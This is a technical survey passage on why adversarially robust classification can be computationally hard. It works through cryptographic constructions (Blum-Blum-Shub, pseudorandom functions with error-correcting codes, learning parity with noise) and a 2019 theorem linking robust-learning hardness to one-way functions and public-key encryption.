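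The result has two weaknesses. First, the robust classifier tolerates only changes of length just under √(log d), while a sample has length about √d. Second, an algorithm that looks at individual samples can sometimes succeed where statistical queries fail. In 2018, the only known examples involved linear equations over finite fields, as in learning parities without noise. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) described a method for real-valued data that beats lower bounds for two other restricted models, but it fails under noise of only inverse-polynomial size. The blurring in the 2018 task is noise of about that size, so this method does not obviously threaten the task's hardness.

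### A generator with a trapdoor

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues replaced the restricted model with a standard cryptographic assumption. They begin with the case they had added to the list. No efficient classifier can separate a pseudorandom generator's outputs (D0) from uniformly random strings (D1), but a slow one can, even robustly. If the generator turns 500 bits into 1,000, fewer than one string in a billion lies within 100 bit flips of an output. A classifier that returns 0 exactly when its input is within 50 flips of an output therefore withstands 50 flips.

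A fast robust classifier needs some secret information, so they switch to a generator with a trapdoor, designed by Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Mike Shub. Its modulus N is the product of two large primes that both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The generator starts with a random square modulo N and repeatedly squares it modulo N. It outputs the parity of each value, followed by the last value in full. (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues run the same sequence in the opposite direction.) The output looks random to anyone who cannot tell squares modulo N from other numbers, and telling them apart is believed to be infeasible without the two primes.

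With N = 77 and starting value 9, the sequence is 9, 4, 16, 25. The output is the parities 1, 0, 0 followed by the number 25. Someone who knows the factors 7 and 11 can run the sequence backwards, because exactly one of the four square roots of each value is also a square. Working back from 25, those roots are 16, 4 and 9, and their parities match the output. A random string of realistic length would almost never pass this check.

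The full task puts the label in front of each string, so an ordinary learner only has to use the first bit. If an attacker overwrites that bit with 0, an efficient learner that doesn't know the primes can only guess.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues state that the fast classifier is as robust as the slow one, but Degwekar and colleagues point out that this is not known. If an attacker flips the last bit of 25, the result is 24, which is not a square modulo 77, so the backward calculation cannot start. The owner of the primes can try to undo every possible change, but a 1,000-bit string has 1,000 possible single-bit changes and about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten changes. The method is efficient only if the number of changes stays constant as n grows. Cryptographers have asked for years whether the primes help if the last value is missing altogether, and nobody knows. An error-correcting code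 around the output would solve the problem by restoring the last value before the check.

### Hiding the label behind a pseudorandom function

Degwekar and colleagues build their own task from an error-correcting code and a pseudorandom function F_k, so it requires only that one-way functions exist. To produce a sample of D_b, choose a random x and output

( b, Encode(x, F_k(x) ⊕ b) )

where ⊕ b means that the preceding bit is flipped if b = 1. The Hamming (7,4) code is enough to show how this works. It encodes four message bits d₁d₂d₃d₄ by appending three check bits, d₁ ⊕ d₂ ⊕ d₄, d₁ ⊕ d₃ ⊕ d₄ and d₂ ⊕ d₃ ⊕ d₄, and it can correct any single error. Let x = 101 and suppose that F_k(101) = 1.

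| Class | Message | Codeword | Full sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1011 | 1011010 | 0 1011010 |
| 1 | 1010 | 1010101 | 1 1010101 |

If an attacker flips the third bit of the class 1 codeword, it becomes 1000101. The first check still passes, but the second and third fail. Only d₃ occurs in exactly those two checks, so the decoder flips it back and recovers the message 1010. Someone with the key computes F_k(101) = 1 and, since the fourth message bit is 0, concludes that the label is 1. This classifier ignores the first bit of the sample, so it withstands any single bit flip.

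A learner can classify untouched samples perfectly by reading the first bit. The attacker overwrites that bit with 0, without looking at the classifier or knowing k. Anyone can still decode x and the fourth message bit from the rest of the sample. But finding the label from them requires predicting F_k(x) from its values at other inputs, which no efficient learner can do noticeably better than by guessing.

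The toy version is easy to learn because F_k has only eight values. A learner that has seen four of them classifies 75% of the attacked samples correctly if the other values are random, and it needs about 22 samples on average to see all eight. With a 128-bit x, a million samples cover about one input in 2¹⁰⁸, so the learner's accuracy on attacked samples is practically 50%.

In the general theorem, the codeword has m bits, where m is proportional to the message length, and the keyed classifier withstands m/8 changes. With a 1,000-bit codeword, it withstands 125 changes, while an attacker can make any efficiently learned classifier useless with just one. Better codes would raise the tolerance to nearly a quarter of the bits. Degwekar and colleagues also sketch a version that approaches half, in which the decoder returns a short list of possible messages and a longer function value identifies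 the right one.

### A simpler proof from any hard learning problem

Gourdeau and colleagues show that the argument works without a pseudorandom function or a sophisticated code. They start with any class of functions that is hard to learn in Valiant's model and replace each input x with a string that repeats every bit of x 2k + 1 times and ends with the label c(x). For k = 1, x = 101 and c(x) = 0, the new string is 111 000 111 0. The last bit is the label, so ordinary learning is trivial. A robust classifier also exists, because a majority vote within each block recovers x after any k changes, and applying c to x then gives the label.

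Suppose an efficient learner could find a classifier h that withstands k changes. We could then use it to learn the original class. We would convert each labelled example into the longer form and give the results to the learner. To predict the label of a new x, we would repeat its bits, append a 0 and apply h. If c(x) is 0, this string is a genuine sample. If c(x) is 1, it is one change away from a genuine sample, and a robust classifier still has to output 1. In both cases h gives the right label, apart from its small error rate. Since the original class is hard to learn, no such learner exists.

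The proof works for both definitions of robust error. It also covers learners that can request labels for inputs they choose, provided the original class is hard for them too. The repetition is inefficient, since with n = 100 and k = 5 it produces strings of 1,101 bits that tolerate only five changes. Gourdeau and colleagues note that BCH codes, a more efficient family, need only about n + k log n bits, or roughly 135 here.

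The starting assumption is weaker than the existence of one-way functions, and researchers believe it is not enough to build one. It concerns only worst-case hardness, whereas the 2019 converse theorem requires a randomly chosen task to be hard.

### When every robust classifier is slow

In the pseudorandom-function task, a classifier that knows the key can be both robust and fast. Replacing F_k with a function that nobody can compute quickly rules out any efficient robust classifier, so better learning methods or more data cannot help. The idea comes from *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019), which suggests that trained classifiers may be fragile because robust ones have to be more complex.

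Nakkiran's first example compares two very simple classifiers. The label y is +1 or −1, and each of n numbers equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. Without an attacker, the sign of the numbers' sum is an excellent predictor of y. For n = 100,000, the sum is on average 2,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of only 316. But an attacker who may change each number by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000. Every linear classifier has some weakness of this kind. Rounding each number to +1 or −1 before adding undoes all the changes, so robustness requires only one extra step, but linear classifiers cannot perform it.

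To show that the difference can be much greater, Nakkiran uses a function g that is hard on average, meaning that no efficient algorithm computes it noticeably better than guessing on random inputs. A function whose values come from coin tosses can serve, because there are far more functions than short programs. Degwekar and colleagues combine g with a code:

D_b = ( b, Encode(x, g(x) ⊕ b) )

The first bit again makes ordinary classification trivial. A slow robust classifier decodes the message and looks up g(x) in a table of all 2ⁿ values. Once the attacker has overwritten the first bit, any efficient classifier that did better than guessing could be used to compute g better than guessing, which is impossible. This proof needs no cryptographic assumption, but producing the samples may be slow. A variant that uses a one-way permutation avoids that drawback. The argument also works for narrower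 notions of efficiency. For instance, if neural networks of a certain size cannot compute g, then no network of that size is robust on the corresponding task.

### Is the giveaway bit artificial?

All the tasks that use a giveaway bit or coordinate are open to the same objection. Each starts with a problem that was already hard, adds the answer to every input, and then lets an attacker erase the answer. Photographs are different because no pixel contains the label. Degwekar and colleagues concede that the hardness of their task comes from the pseudorandom function F_k, not from the changes to the inputs.

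In a variant by Nakkiran, the label is still planted in the data but is less conspicuous. The variant encodes it in the differences between pairs of numbers from 0 to 1. For class 0, the two numbers in a pair are equal, such as 0.37 and 0.37. For class 1, the second is larger by 0.1 (starting again from 0 after 1), as in 0.37 and 0.47. Each number on its own is uniformly distributed in both classes, so no single number reveals the label. An attacker who may change each number by 0.05 can erase the difference by moving 0.37 and 0.47 to 0.42 and 0.42. The input x is encoded in the same way but with a difference of 0.5, which is too large for the attacker to erase.

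A task based on learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of decoding a random linear code, answers the objection better. In a linear code, the sum of any two codewords (modulo 2) is also a codeword. D0 produces random codewords of such a code, and D1 produces codewords with every bit flipped. No bit contains the label, and the codewords don't encode some other hard problem.

Ordinary learning is straightforward. Once a learner has collected enough samples of D0, it can use linear algebra to check whether any new string belongs to the code. It can also produce new samples of D0 by adding up a random selection of the strings it has seen, and new samples of D1 by flipping every bit of such a sum, so it has fully learned both distributions. In the pseudorandom-function task, by contrast, an efficient learner cannot produce new samples.

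### How sparse checks make a classifier robust

A parity check of a linear code is a set of positions in which every codeword has an even number of ones. A random code has many parity checks, but each typically covers about half the positions. Such a check is useless after an attack, because even a few random flips are about as likely to change an odd number of its positions as an even number. A sparse check covers only a few positions, so most flips miss it. Degwekar and colleagues' robust classifier uses a secret list of sparse checks, written as the rows of a matrix E.

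For n = 900, the strings have 8n = 7,200 bits, and E has 900 rows with nine ones each. Every check gives 0 on a codeword and, because nine is odd, 1 on its complement. An attacker may flip up to 30 bits. Each position belongs to about 1.1 checks on average and almost never to more than nine, so the attacker can change the results of at most 270 checks. A sample from D0 therefore produces at most 270 ones, and a sample from D1 at least 630. The classifier counts the ones and outputs 0 if there are fewer than 450.

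In general, each row of E has t ones, where t is an odd number just under √n/3, and the attacker may change up to √n bits. Samples from D0 then produce at most n/3 ones and samples from D1 at least 2n/3, so the argument works with a threshold of n/2. The paper instead prints a rule that outputs 0 if there are at most n ones. That must be a slip, because E has only n rows, so the printed classifier would always output 0. The proof's figure for D1, 2n − n/3, is also based on twice as many rows as E has.

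The learner can work out the whole code, but the secret checks must stay hidden from it. To hide them, the builder of the code chooses another matrix A with n random rows and adds a random combination of these rows to each row of E. The code consists of all strings that satisfy the rows of A and the disguised rows. Each disguised row is a codeword of a random code with t random errors added, so it looks random under the LPN assumption. The builder can subtract the combinations to recover E.

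The attacker only has to flip t random bits, nine in the example. The proof that this defeats every efficient learner uses LPN twice, first to show that the learner cannot tell the code from a random one, and then to show that a random codeword with t random flips looks like a random string. The complement of a random string is also random, so the two classes look alike. Degwekar and colleagues observe that this is the security proof of a public-key encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003.

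At n = 900 the task is still too small to be hard. The code has dimension 5,400, so a learner can guess a set of 5,400 positions that determine a codeword. About once in 270,000 attempts, none of the nine flips falls among them, and linear algebra then recovers the original codeword. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as 4ᵗ for t flips. At n = 90,000 the attacker flips 99 bits and recovery takes about 10⁵⁹ attempts or more, while the owner of E still classifies correctly after 300 changes.

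A slow classifier could withstand changes to a constant fraction of the bits, which is far more than √n. With that much noise, even a trapdoor may not help. Degwekar and colleagues assume that no short piece of information about a random code, however long it takes to compute, makes it possible to efficiently recognise codewords with a constant fraction of errors. Under this assumption, a version of the task has a slow robust classifier but no efficient one. It uses codes with 2ⁿ codewords of length 8n, for which codewords and complements typically differ in at least 29% of positions. A slow classifier can therefore withstand changes to about 14% of the bits, and an attacker who flips a random 10% defeats every efficient classifier. The paper's formal theorem allows 2n changes, or 25% of the bits, which is too many for any classifier to be robust, but the 10% in its outline is within the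 limit.

Degwekar and colleagues build similar tasks from learning with errors, a relative of LPN in which the entries are numbers modulo some large q and the noise shifts each entry a little. They find these coding tasks more natural than the one with the planted bit, because people had studied how to recognise noisy codewords long before robust classification. They admit that this judgement is subjective. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had already said that proving hardness for natural data was the most important open question about their thesis. They expected it to be difficult, partly because nobody agrees on what the natural distribution of images is.

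## 2019: a task that is hard to learn robustly yields a one-way function

The 2018 and 2019 tasks are built from a hard problem, usually a cryptographic one, so that a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find it. Degwekar and colleagues also proved a theorem in the opposite direction. Any task that is hard to learn robustly yields a one-way function, even if nobody built cryptography into the task.

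### The theorem

A procedure called Samp picks a task (D0, D1) at random. Fix an allowed distance d. Theorem 9.1 in the paper has two conditions:

- **A robust classifier exists.** Each task has a classifier R such that, for b = 0 and for b = 1, a random sample x of D_b has probability at least 0.9 that R outputs b on every input within distance d of x.
- **One efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner.** The attacker P turns x into some x̃ within distance d of x. Every efficient algorithm L that can draw samples from D0 and D1 and then receives x̃ satisfies Pr[ L(x̃) = b ] ≤ 0.6, where x comes from D_b and b from a fair coin.

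If both conditions hold, one-way functions exist.

The probability of 0.6 is taken over the whole experiment, including the choice of task, so a learner may do very well on a few tasks if it does badly on the rest. P may also draw samples from D0 and D1, but it has no access to the classifier it attacks.

These conditions are easier to meet than the paper's definition of a hard task, which requires that some robust classifier be right with probability 0.99 and that learners do only negligibly better than guessing. The theorem therefore also covers tasks on which learners do better than that, as long as they are right at most 60% of the time.

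Neither condition requires ordinary learning to be easy. If P returns x unchanged, the condition on learners means that even unmodified samples are hard to classify, and the theorem closely resembles the one Blum and colleagues proved in 1993. The new case is a task that is easy until an attacker interferes. The construction with a pseudorandom function and an error-correcting code builds such a task from one-way functions, so tasks of this kind exist if and only if one-way functions do.

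### The proof when everyone knows the task

We assume for now that there is only one task and that everyone knows how to sample it. We write P(D0) for the distribution of P(x) when we draw x from D0, and define P(D1) in the same way.

These two distributions are far apart. P moves x by at most d, and with probability at least 0.9 the classifier R correctly classifies every point within d of x, including P(x). So R outputs 1 on at least 90% of samples from P(D1) and on at most 10% of samples from P(D0). R therefore distinguishes the two distributions with advantage at least 0.8, so their statistical distance is at least 0.8.

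An efficient algorithm, though, can distinguish them only weakly. An efficient test with advantage a would give a classifier that is correct with probability 1/2 + a/2. No efficient classifier is correct with probability above 0.6, so a is at most 0.2.

P(D0) and P(D1) are not quite an EFID pair, because 0.2 is not negligible. But 0.8 and 0.2 are far enough apart for the proof of the EFID lemma to work anyway. Let f take a bit b and random coins, use the coins to draw x from D_b and run P, and output P(x). If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could return a nearly random preimage of P(x). This preimage contains a bit b′, and by the single-draw bound

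Pr[ b′ = b ] ≥ 1/2 + 0.8²/2 = 0.82

apart from an error that can be as small as desired. So an efficient algorithm would classify P's outputs with 82% accuracy, although the theorem assumes that none gets beyond 60%. One-way functions must therefore exist.

### How much room the constants leave

The figure of 0.82 is a worst case. The exact accuracy of a single draw is 1/2 + TD/2, where

TD = ½ · Σ (p₀ − p₁)² / (p₀ + p₁)

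and the sum runs over all inputs, with p₀ and p₁ the probabilities that the two distributions give to an input. This quantity is the triangular discrimination. Berman, Degwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime*, use the fact that it always lies between Δ² and Δ, where Δ is the statistical distance. At Δ = 0.8, a single draw is therefore right between 82% and 90% of the time. The low end occurs if every input leaves the same doubt, with odds of nine to one for one class. The high end occurs if 80% of inputs could only have come from one class and the other 20% are equally likely under both. In that case random guessing according to the odds loses nothing.

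Taking a majority vote over many draws raises the accuracy to nearly (1 + Δ)/2 in every case. The table gives the guaranteed figures for robust classifiers of different quality.

| Accuracy of R on whole neighbourhoods | Distance between P(D0) and P(D1) | Accuracy from a single draw | Accuracy approached by a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 98% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 82% | 90% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 62.5% | 75% |
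| 70% | 0.40 | 58% | 70% |

If learners cannot beat 60%, a single draw gives a contradiction when R is right at least 73% of the time. With the vote, R only has to be right noticeably more than 60% of the time. This explains a small discrepancy in the 2019 paper. A footnote to the formal proof allows any constant distance α and advantage β with α² > β, while Degwekar and colleagues require only α > β in their outline. Both are correct, but α > β needs the vote. Berman and colleagues prove a related result for every noticeable gap between α and β. In their problem, an algorithm receives two sampling programs and must decide whether their outputs are far apart or close together.

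### Why the function must output a training set

In Theorem 9.1 the learner doesn't know the task. Samp has picked one at random, and the learner sees only samples from it. For this case Degwekar and colleagues cite a version of the lemma in which the pair of distributions comes from a family and the tests have only sample access. They call it folklore and do not write out the function that it would produce. The choice of function needs some care:

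| Output of f besides P(x) | Are the outputs for b = 0 and b = 1 far apart? | Could a learner use an inverter for f? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not always | Yes, but b′ may be no better than a guess |
| The description of the task | Yes, at least 0.8 | No, because the learner has no description to give it |
| A labelled training set | Yes, if the set is large enough | Yes |

The top row fails for the pseudorandom-function task, because averaging over the hidden keys makes P(D0) and P(D1) almost identical. If f also output the key, the two would be separated again, but an inverter for f would then need the key as input, and a learner doesn't have it.

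The argument for the bottom row is not in the paper. Let t stand for the random bits that Samp uses to pick the task, and suppose there are ℓ of them. Define

f(t, b, coins) = ( (x₁, b₁), …, (x_m, b_m), P(x) )

The coins determine the labels b₁, …, b_m, a sample x_i from D_{b_i} for each of them, one more sample x from D_b, and everything P does, including any samples it asks for. All the samples come from the task that t describes. An efficient algorithm can compute f if Samp, the two distributions and P are all efficient and m is polynomial in n. (The statement of Theorem 9.1 does not mention that the task must be samplable, but the proof depends on it.)

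An efficient algorithm that guesses b from the output of f is a learner, because it takes m labelled samples and one changed input and outputs a class. By assumption, it is right at most 60% of the time.

It remains to show that the outputs for b = 0 and b = 1 are far apart even though t is hidden. It is enough to find one procedure, however slow, that usually recovers b. An exhaustive search like the one in the 2018 theorem on sample sizes does this. It tries the robust classifier R_t for each of the 2^ℓ values of t, picks the first that is correct on the whole neighbourhood of at least 85% of the training samples, and applies it to P(x).

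The classifier for the true task manages about 90%. The danger is a bad candidate that gets through by luck. Call a candidate bad if it is right on the whole neighbourhood for less than 80% of the true task's samples. Take ℓ = 1,000 and m = 100,000. The chance that a given bad candidate reaches 85% is below e⁻⁸³⁷, and there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, or about e⁶⁹³. So the chance that any bad candidate gets through is below 10⁻⁶⁰. The procedure is therefore right about P(x) at least 80% of the time, apart from a vanishing error. An accuracy of 0.8 corresponds to an advantage of 0.6, so the distance is at least 0.6, and a single random preimage gives

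Pr[ b′ = b ] ≥ 1/2 + 0.6²/2 = 0.68

This still exceeds 0.6, so the contradiction holds. The training set needs about a hundred samples per bit of t, whatever the length of t, though around 83 is already enough. A larger training set allows a stricter threshold, which brings the distance back towards 0.8 and the accuracy of a single draw towards 0.82.

So if one-way functions did not exist, a learner could proceed as follows:

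1. Draw m labelled samples from the unknown task and store them.
2. On receiving a changed input x̃, pass the stored samples together with x̃ to the algorithm that returns random preimages of f.
3. Read the bit b′ in the preimage and output it.

As in the 1993 proof of Blum and colleagues, the preimage contains an explanation of the data, here a task t′, which need not be the true one. Unlike in that proof, the data to be explained include the attacker's changes.

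The pseudorandom-function task needs far fewer samples because the keyed classifier never fails on a sample. With a 128-bit key, 150 samples almost certainly rule out every wrong key.

The theorem of Naor and Rothblum on sources with a secret state leads to a similar conclusion if the task description is treated as the secret. Their general bound is much larger, partly because it must also cover sources whose behaviour changes over time. With 2¹²⁸ possible secrets and both error parameters at 0.1, it comes to about 82 million observations. They also show that the bound can use the entropy of the secret in place of its length. If Samp tosses a million coins but ends up choosing among only 2¹²⁸ tasks, the bound can therefore be calculated with 128 bits instead of a million.

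For the coding task based on learning parity with noise, the output of f does not need to include a training set. A learner can work out the whole code from samples of D0, so f can output the code next to P(x). Only the sparse checks stay hidden. The proof for a known task then applies, with a distance of at least 0.8.

### The robust classifier may be slow

Degwekar and colleagues first state their result informally, for tasks "where an efficient robust classifier exists". The proof does not use this efficiency, because R appears only in the lower bound on statistical distance, which allows tests of any running time. In the version with a training set, the procedure that recovers b is inefficient anyway, since it may try 2^ℓ candidates.

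So the theorem also applies to tasks whose only robust classifiers are slow, provided that the data is samplable. The 2019 paper contains an example. It uses a one-way permutation π, which is a one-way function that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings, and a hard-core bit h. Anyone who has x can compute h(x), but no efficient algorithm that sees only π(x) can predict h(x) noticeably better than by guessing. To sample D_b, choose a random x and output

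( b, Encode(π(x), h(x) ⊕ b) )

Sampling is fast because the sampler picks x first and computes π(x) from it. The attacker overwrites the leading b. A robust classifier decodes the message, searches all 2ⁿ strings for x, computes h(x) and compares. The task is fully public, with no hidden key. Theorem 9.1 applies and yields a one-way function, as expected for a task built from one, but the same reasoning would hold for a task of unknown origin.

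If a task is fixed and one fast program classifies it robustly, the theorem's condition on learners cannot hold. A "learner" could ignore its samples and output that program, which would be right on P(x) at least 90% of the time. This is true even if nobody knows the program, because the condition covers every efficient algorithm, known or not. When fast robust classifiers exist, the theorem therefore applies only to tasks that Samp picks at random from a large family. These are the tasks in the informal statement, and for them the function generally has to output a training set.

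### The theorem read backwards

If one-way functions do not exist, then no samplable task satisfies both conditions of Theorem 9.1. So whenever a samplable family of tasks has robust classifiers, every efficient attacker must fail against some efficient learner, in the sense that this learner gets more than 60% of the attacked inputs right. The proof gives more than 60% if it uses a larger training set and a majority vote over many preimages. In its sharper form the converse reads:

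> Suppose that infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist, and that each task in a samplable family has a classifier that, for each class, with probability at least 0.9 over an input x from that class, is right on every point within distance d of x. Let P be an efficient attacker that moves each input by at most d. Then for every polynomial p there is an efficient learner whose classifier, for all large enough n, is right about P(x) with probability at least 0.9 − 1/p(n), averaged over the tasks.

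If only ordinary one-way functions are missing, the guarantee holds at infinitely many input lengths but perhaps not at all large ones.

The attacker P is chosen before the learner, so the learner can have the code of P and Samp built in. The proof therefore gives a separate learner for each attacker, not one learner that works for all of them. The accuracy guarantee also covers only the point P(x), not the whole neighbourhood of x. The classifier may be wrong at other points near x, and an attacker designed against it might find them. The abstract's claim that otherwise "we can quickly learn an efficient robust classifier" is thus stronger than the result proved, which is an efficient classifier that withstands one attacker fixed in advance.

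The argument extends to a short list of attackers. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin and either applies P or leaves x alone. This is still one fixed, efficient attacker, so some learner reaches, say, 89% accuracy against it. Even if the classifier is perfect on untouched inputs, it must be right on at least 78% of the inputs that P changed to average 89%, and vice versa. So one classifier can handle both clean and attacked inputs, though with a lower guaranteed accuracy.

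An 89% guarantee also doesn't imply that the learner is fast in practice. The learner runs in polynomial time because it uses a polynomial-time inverter, which must exist if one-way functions do not, but the exponent in the inverter's running time could be enormous.

### From the robust classifier to a decryption key

For some tasks, P(D0) and P(D1) give not only a one-way function but also public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues sketch the scheme in a short paragraph:

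- To encrypt a bit b, sample x from D_b and send P(x).
- To decrypt, apply the robust classifier R to the message.

The attacker serves as the encryption algorithm. R recovers b because it withstands P, and an eavesdropper who could recover b would be a successful learner. R must be fast here because the receiver has to run it.

With the constants of Theorem 9.1, this would be a poor cipher. The receiver misreads up to 10% of the bits, and an eavesdropper may guess up to 60% of them correctly. Two standard tricks improve it. First, the sender can split b into four random bits whose sum modulo 2 is b and encrypt each under a separate task. An eavesdropper needs all four, so the advantage of 0.2 shrinks to roughly 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, but the receiver's accuracy also drops to about 70%. The sender then repeats this process 25 times with fresh tasks and fresh splits, and the receiver takes a majority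 vote. The vote is right about 98% of the time, while the eavesdropper's advantage grows to at most 25 × 0.0016 = 0.04, an accuracy of 52%. Using more bits per split and more repetitions brings the receiver's accuracy as close to 100%, and the eavesdropper's as close to 50%, as needed.

Berman and colleagues mention this kind of amplification as an application of Amit Sahai and Salil Vadhan's polarization lemma, which makes distant pairs of distributions more distant and close pairs closer. The lemma is known to work for constants with α² > β, a condition met here because 0.8² = 0.64 is well above 0.2.

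Degwekar and colleagues name two requirements that a task may not meet. One is that the sender can make samples of D0 and D1 that nobody has seen before, either by running a published sampling program or by learning to generate them from published examples. Reusing published samples would not work. In the pseudorandom-function task, for example, P overwrites only the first bit, so an eavesdropper could find the rest of the message among the published samples and read off the label.

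The receiver must be able to sample a task together with its robust classifier. It publishes what the sender needs and keeps the classifier as the secret key. If Samp produces only the task, the receiver has no advantage over the eavesdropper.

The tasks built in 2019 differ in which ingredients they supply:

| Task | Fresh samples for the sender | Task drawn together with a fast robust classifier |
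|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom function and code | No | Yes, the key k |
| One-way permutation and code | Yes, from the public program | No, robust classification means inverting π |
| Learning parity with noise | Yes, by adding up known codewords | Yes, the sparse checks |
| Learning with errors | Yes, by linear algebra | Yes, a secret matrix with small entries |

The "no" in the top row is expected, because that task needs only one-way functions, and nobody knows how to get public-key encryption from those alone. Degwekar and colleagues call the task's samples "evasive", because seeing many of them does not help anyone make another.

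The one-way permutation fails for the opposite reason, since everyone can encrypt but nobody can decrypt. If π had a trapdoor that made it easy to invert, the receiver could keep the trapdoor, and sending π(x) together with h(x) ⊕ b would be a well-known way to encrypt a single bit b. The error-correcting code and the leading bit would then be unnecessary.

The task from learning parity with noise supplies both ingredients, so it gives a complete scheme, which is Alekhnovich's. At n = 900 the sender picks a random codeword for b = 0 or the complement of one for b = 1, flips nine random bits and sends all 7,200. The nine flips change at most 81 of the receiver's 900 checks, apart from rare exceptions. A message of 0 therefore produces at most 81 ones and a message of 1 at least 819, and the receiver can hardly confuse them. (At a secure size, the message for a single bit would be several hundred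 thousand bits long.)

For a natural task, the sender's ingredient is often the easier one to find. Anyone with a camera can take new photographs of cats and dogs. But as Degwekar and colleagues point out, natural tasks do not come with a secret robust classifier. The obvious robust classifier for photographs is a human being, and the eavesdropper can look at the photographs too.

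## What the 2019 theorem requires of the attacker and the data

Theorem 9.1 constructs a one-way function from a task that is hard to learn robustly, provided that one efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner, an efficient algorithm generates the data, and a randomly chosen task is hard at every large input length. Weakening these conditions weakens the conclusion, and the proof gives no conclusion if the data can't be sampled efficiently.

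### One attacker for all learners

The attacker in Theorem 9.1 is universal, meaning that it never looks at the classifier it faces. Read backwards, the theorem therefore guarantees only that

*for every attacker P, there is a learner L that withstands P.*

Anyone who wants a robust classifier needs the opposite order,

*there is a learner L that withstands every attacker P,*

including attackers that study L's classifier before they choose a change.

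A small example shows the difference between the two statements. Let every sample of D0 be 000 and every sample of D1 be 111, let the attacker flip one bit, and suppose that learners can only produce classifiers that output a single bit of the input. An attacker that cannot query the classifier can't guarantee success more than a third of the time, because the learner may choose its bit at random. So for each such attacker, some learner does well. But if the attacker can query the classifier, it can find the chosen bit by flipping each bit in turn, and then succeed every time.

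Degwekar and colleagues call a task hard in a weaker sense if some efficient adaptive attacker, meaning one with query access to the classifier, makes the classifier wrong at least 40% of the time. The attackers in their own tasks are universal, since they only overwrite the leading bit or flip random bits. They point out that using universal attackers makes their examples stronger and their converse theorem weaker. In 2019 they did not know whether a task that is hard only against adaptive attackers also yields cryptography.

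### Where the proof stops working

The one-way function in the proof outputs P(x). If P is adaptive, it needs a classifier to query, so the function must include a learner L₁ that trains one. If one-way functions do not exist, this function can be inverted, and the inverter gives a new learner L₂ that is usually right about the changes P makes when it queries L₁'s classifier. But P may still defeat L₂ by querying L₂'s classifier and making different changes, so there is no contradiction.

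Repeating the step with a function in which P faces L₁ or L₂ at random would give a learner L₃ that handles both kinds of change, but P can query L₃'s classifier too. The running times also grow quickly. If inverting a function takes the square of the time needed to compute it, and L₁ takes n² steps, then L₂ takes n⁴, L₃ takes n⁸ and L₁₀ takes n¹⁰²⁴. The running time stays polynomial for any fixed number of rounds, but the argument doesn't show that a fixed number is enough.

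### The min-max argument

A universal attacker does exist if one limits the learners' running time. Degwekar and colleagues observe that if there is an adaptive attacker, then for every time bound T there is an attacker P_T that runs in time polynomial in T and, without querying them, defeats all classifiers that run in time T or less. They cite standard min-max arguments for this but omit the details, which one can fill in as follows.

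John von Neumann's min-max theorem applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Here one player picks a classifier and the other picks an attacker, and both may choose at random. Suppose that for every random mixture of classifiers, some attacker succeeds with probability at least v against a classifier drawn from that mixture. Then a single random mixture of attackers succeeds with probability at least v against every classifier.

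So the task is to attack a given mixture without knowing which classifier will come out of it. The attacker draws k classifiers from the mixture itself, training them on its own samples if necessary, and lets them vote. The vote is also an efficient classifier as long as T and k are polynomial, so the adaptive attacker can query it and make it wrong 40% of the time. Whenever the vote is wrong about some x′, at least half of the k classifiers are wrong about x′. A typical member of the mixture is therefore wrong at least 20% of the time. (If k is large enough in proportion to n, this also holds for a fresh member, with a small loss.)

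This step fails in the three-bit example, because the majority of the three bits is still correct after any single flip. The argument requires an adaptive attacker that defeats majority votes of classifiers as well as individual classifiers. An attacker that defeats every efficient classifier meets this requirement.

The min-max theorem now gives a mixture of attackers that succeeds nearly 20% of the time against every classifier with running time T. The mixture might contain a huge number of attackers, but a random selection from it is almost as good. A program can read at most T bits of its own code in T steps, so there are only about 2ᵀ classifiers to defeat, and a selection P_T of size proportional to T is enough for all of them.

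The proof of Theorem 9.1 would work with an attacker that succeeds 20% of the time. Learners would then be right at most 80% of the time, so their advantage would be at most 0.6. This is below the distance of 0.8 between the two attacked distributions, and the voting version of the EFID lemma applies to any such gap.

The obstacle is that P_T is slower than any classifier it defeats, because it runs votes among classifiers that each take up to T steps. If T = n³ and k is proportional to n, the function that outputs P_T(x) takes at least about n⁴ steps, while the guarantee covers only classifiers that take at most n³. A larger T raises both running times, but a one-way function must run in a fixed polynomial time and resist inverters that run in any polynomial time, including n¹⁰⁰.

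Functions that take longer to compute than the inverters they resist exist without any assumption. By the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result about running times, some yes-or-no question about n-bit strings has an algorithm that takes n⁴ steps but none that takes n³. Let q(x) be the answer for x, written as a bit, and define

f(x, c) = ( x, c ⊕ q(x) )

Recovering c requires q(x), so no algorithm inverts f on all inputs in n³ steps. Anyone who has enough time to compute f can also invert it, so f is useless for cryptography.

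Adaptive hardness does imply P ≠ NP if the task has fast robust classifiers with short descriptions. This is a weaker conclusion, because P ≠ NP is not known to give a one-way function. Suppose that P = NP. A learner could then efficiently find a short, fast program that correctly classifies the whole neighbourhood of at least 85% of its training samples, if one exists. The search has two layers ("there is a program such that, for all changes, ..."), but P = NP makes such problems easy too. By the same counting argument as in the proof of Theorem 9.1, the program would correctly classify the whole neighbourhood of about 80% of new samples. No attacker of any kind could then reach 40%, so the task would not be adaptively hard.

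### Data that an efficient algorithm can generate

The function in the proof draws a sample and runs the attacker P on it. A one-way function must be efficient to compute, so both steps must be efficient. The proof therefore does not cover an attacker that finds its changes by exhaustive search, or data that no efficient algorithm can generate.

Two of the 2019 tasks differ almost only in how hard they are to sample. The task in Theorem 8.2 of Degwekar and colleagues hides the label behind a random function g, and the task in Theorem 8.3 hides it behind a one-way permutation π and its hard-core bit h. Both have slow robust classifiers, but only the second can be sampled efficiently.

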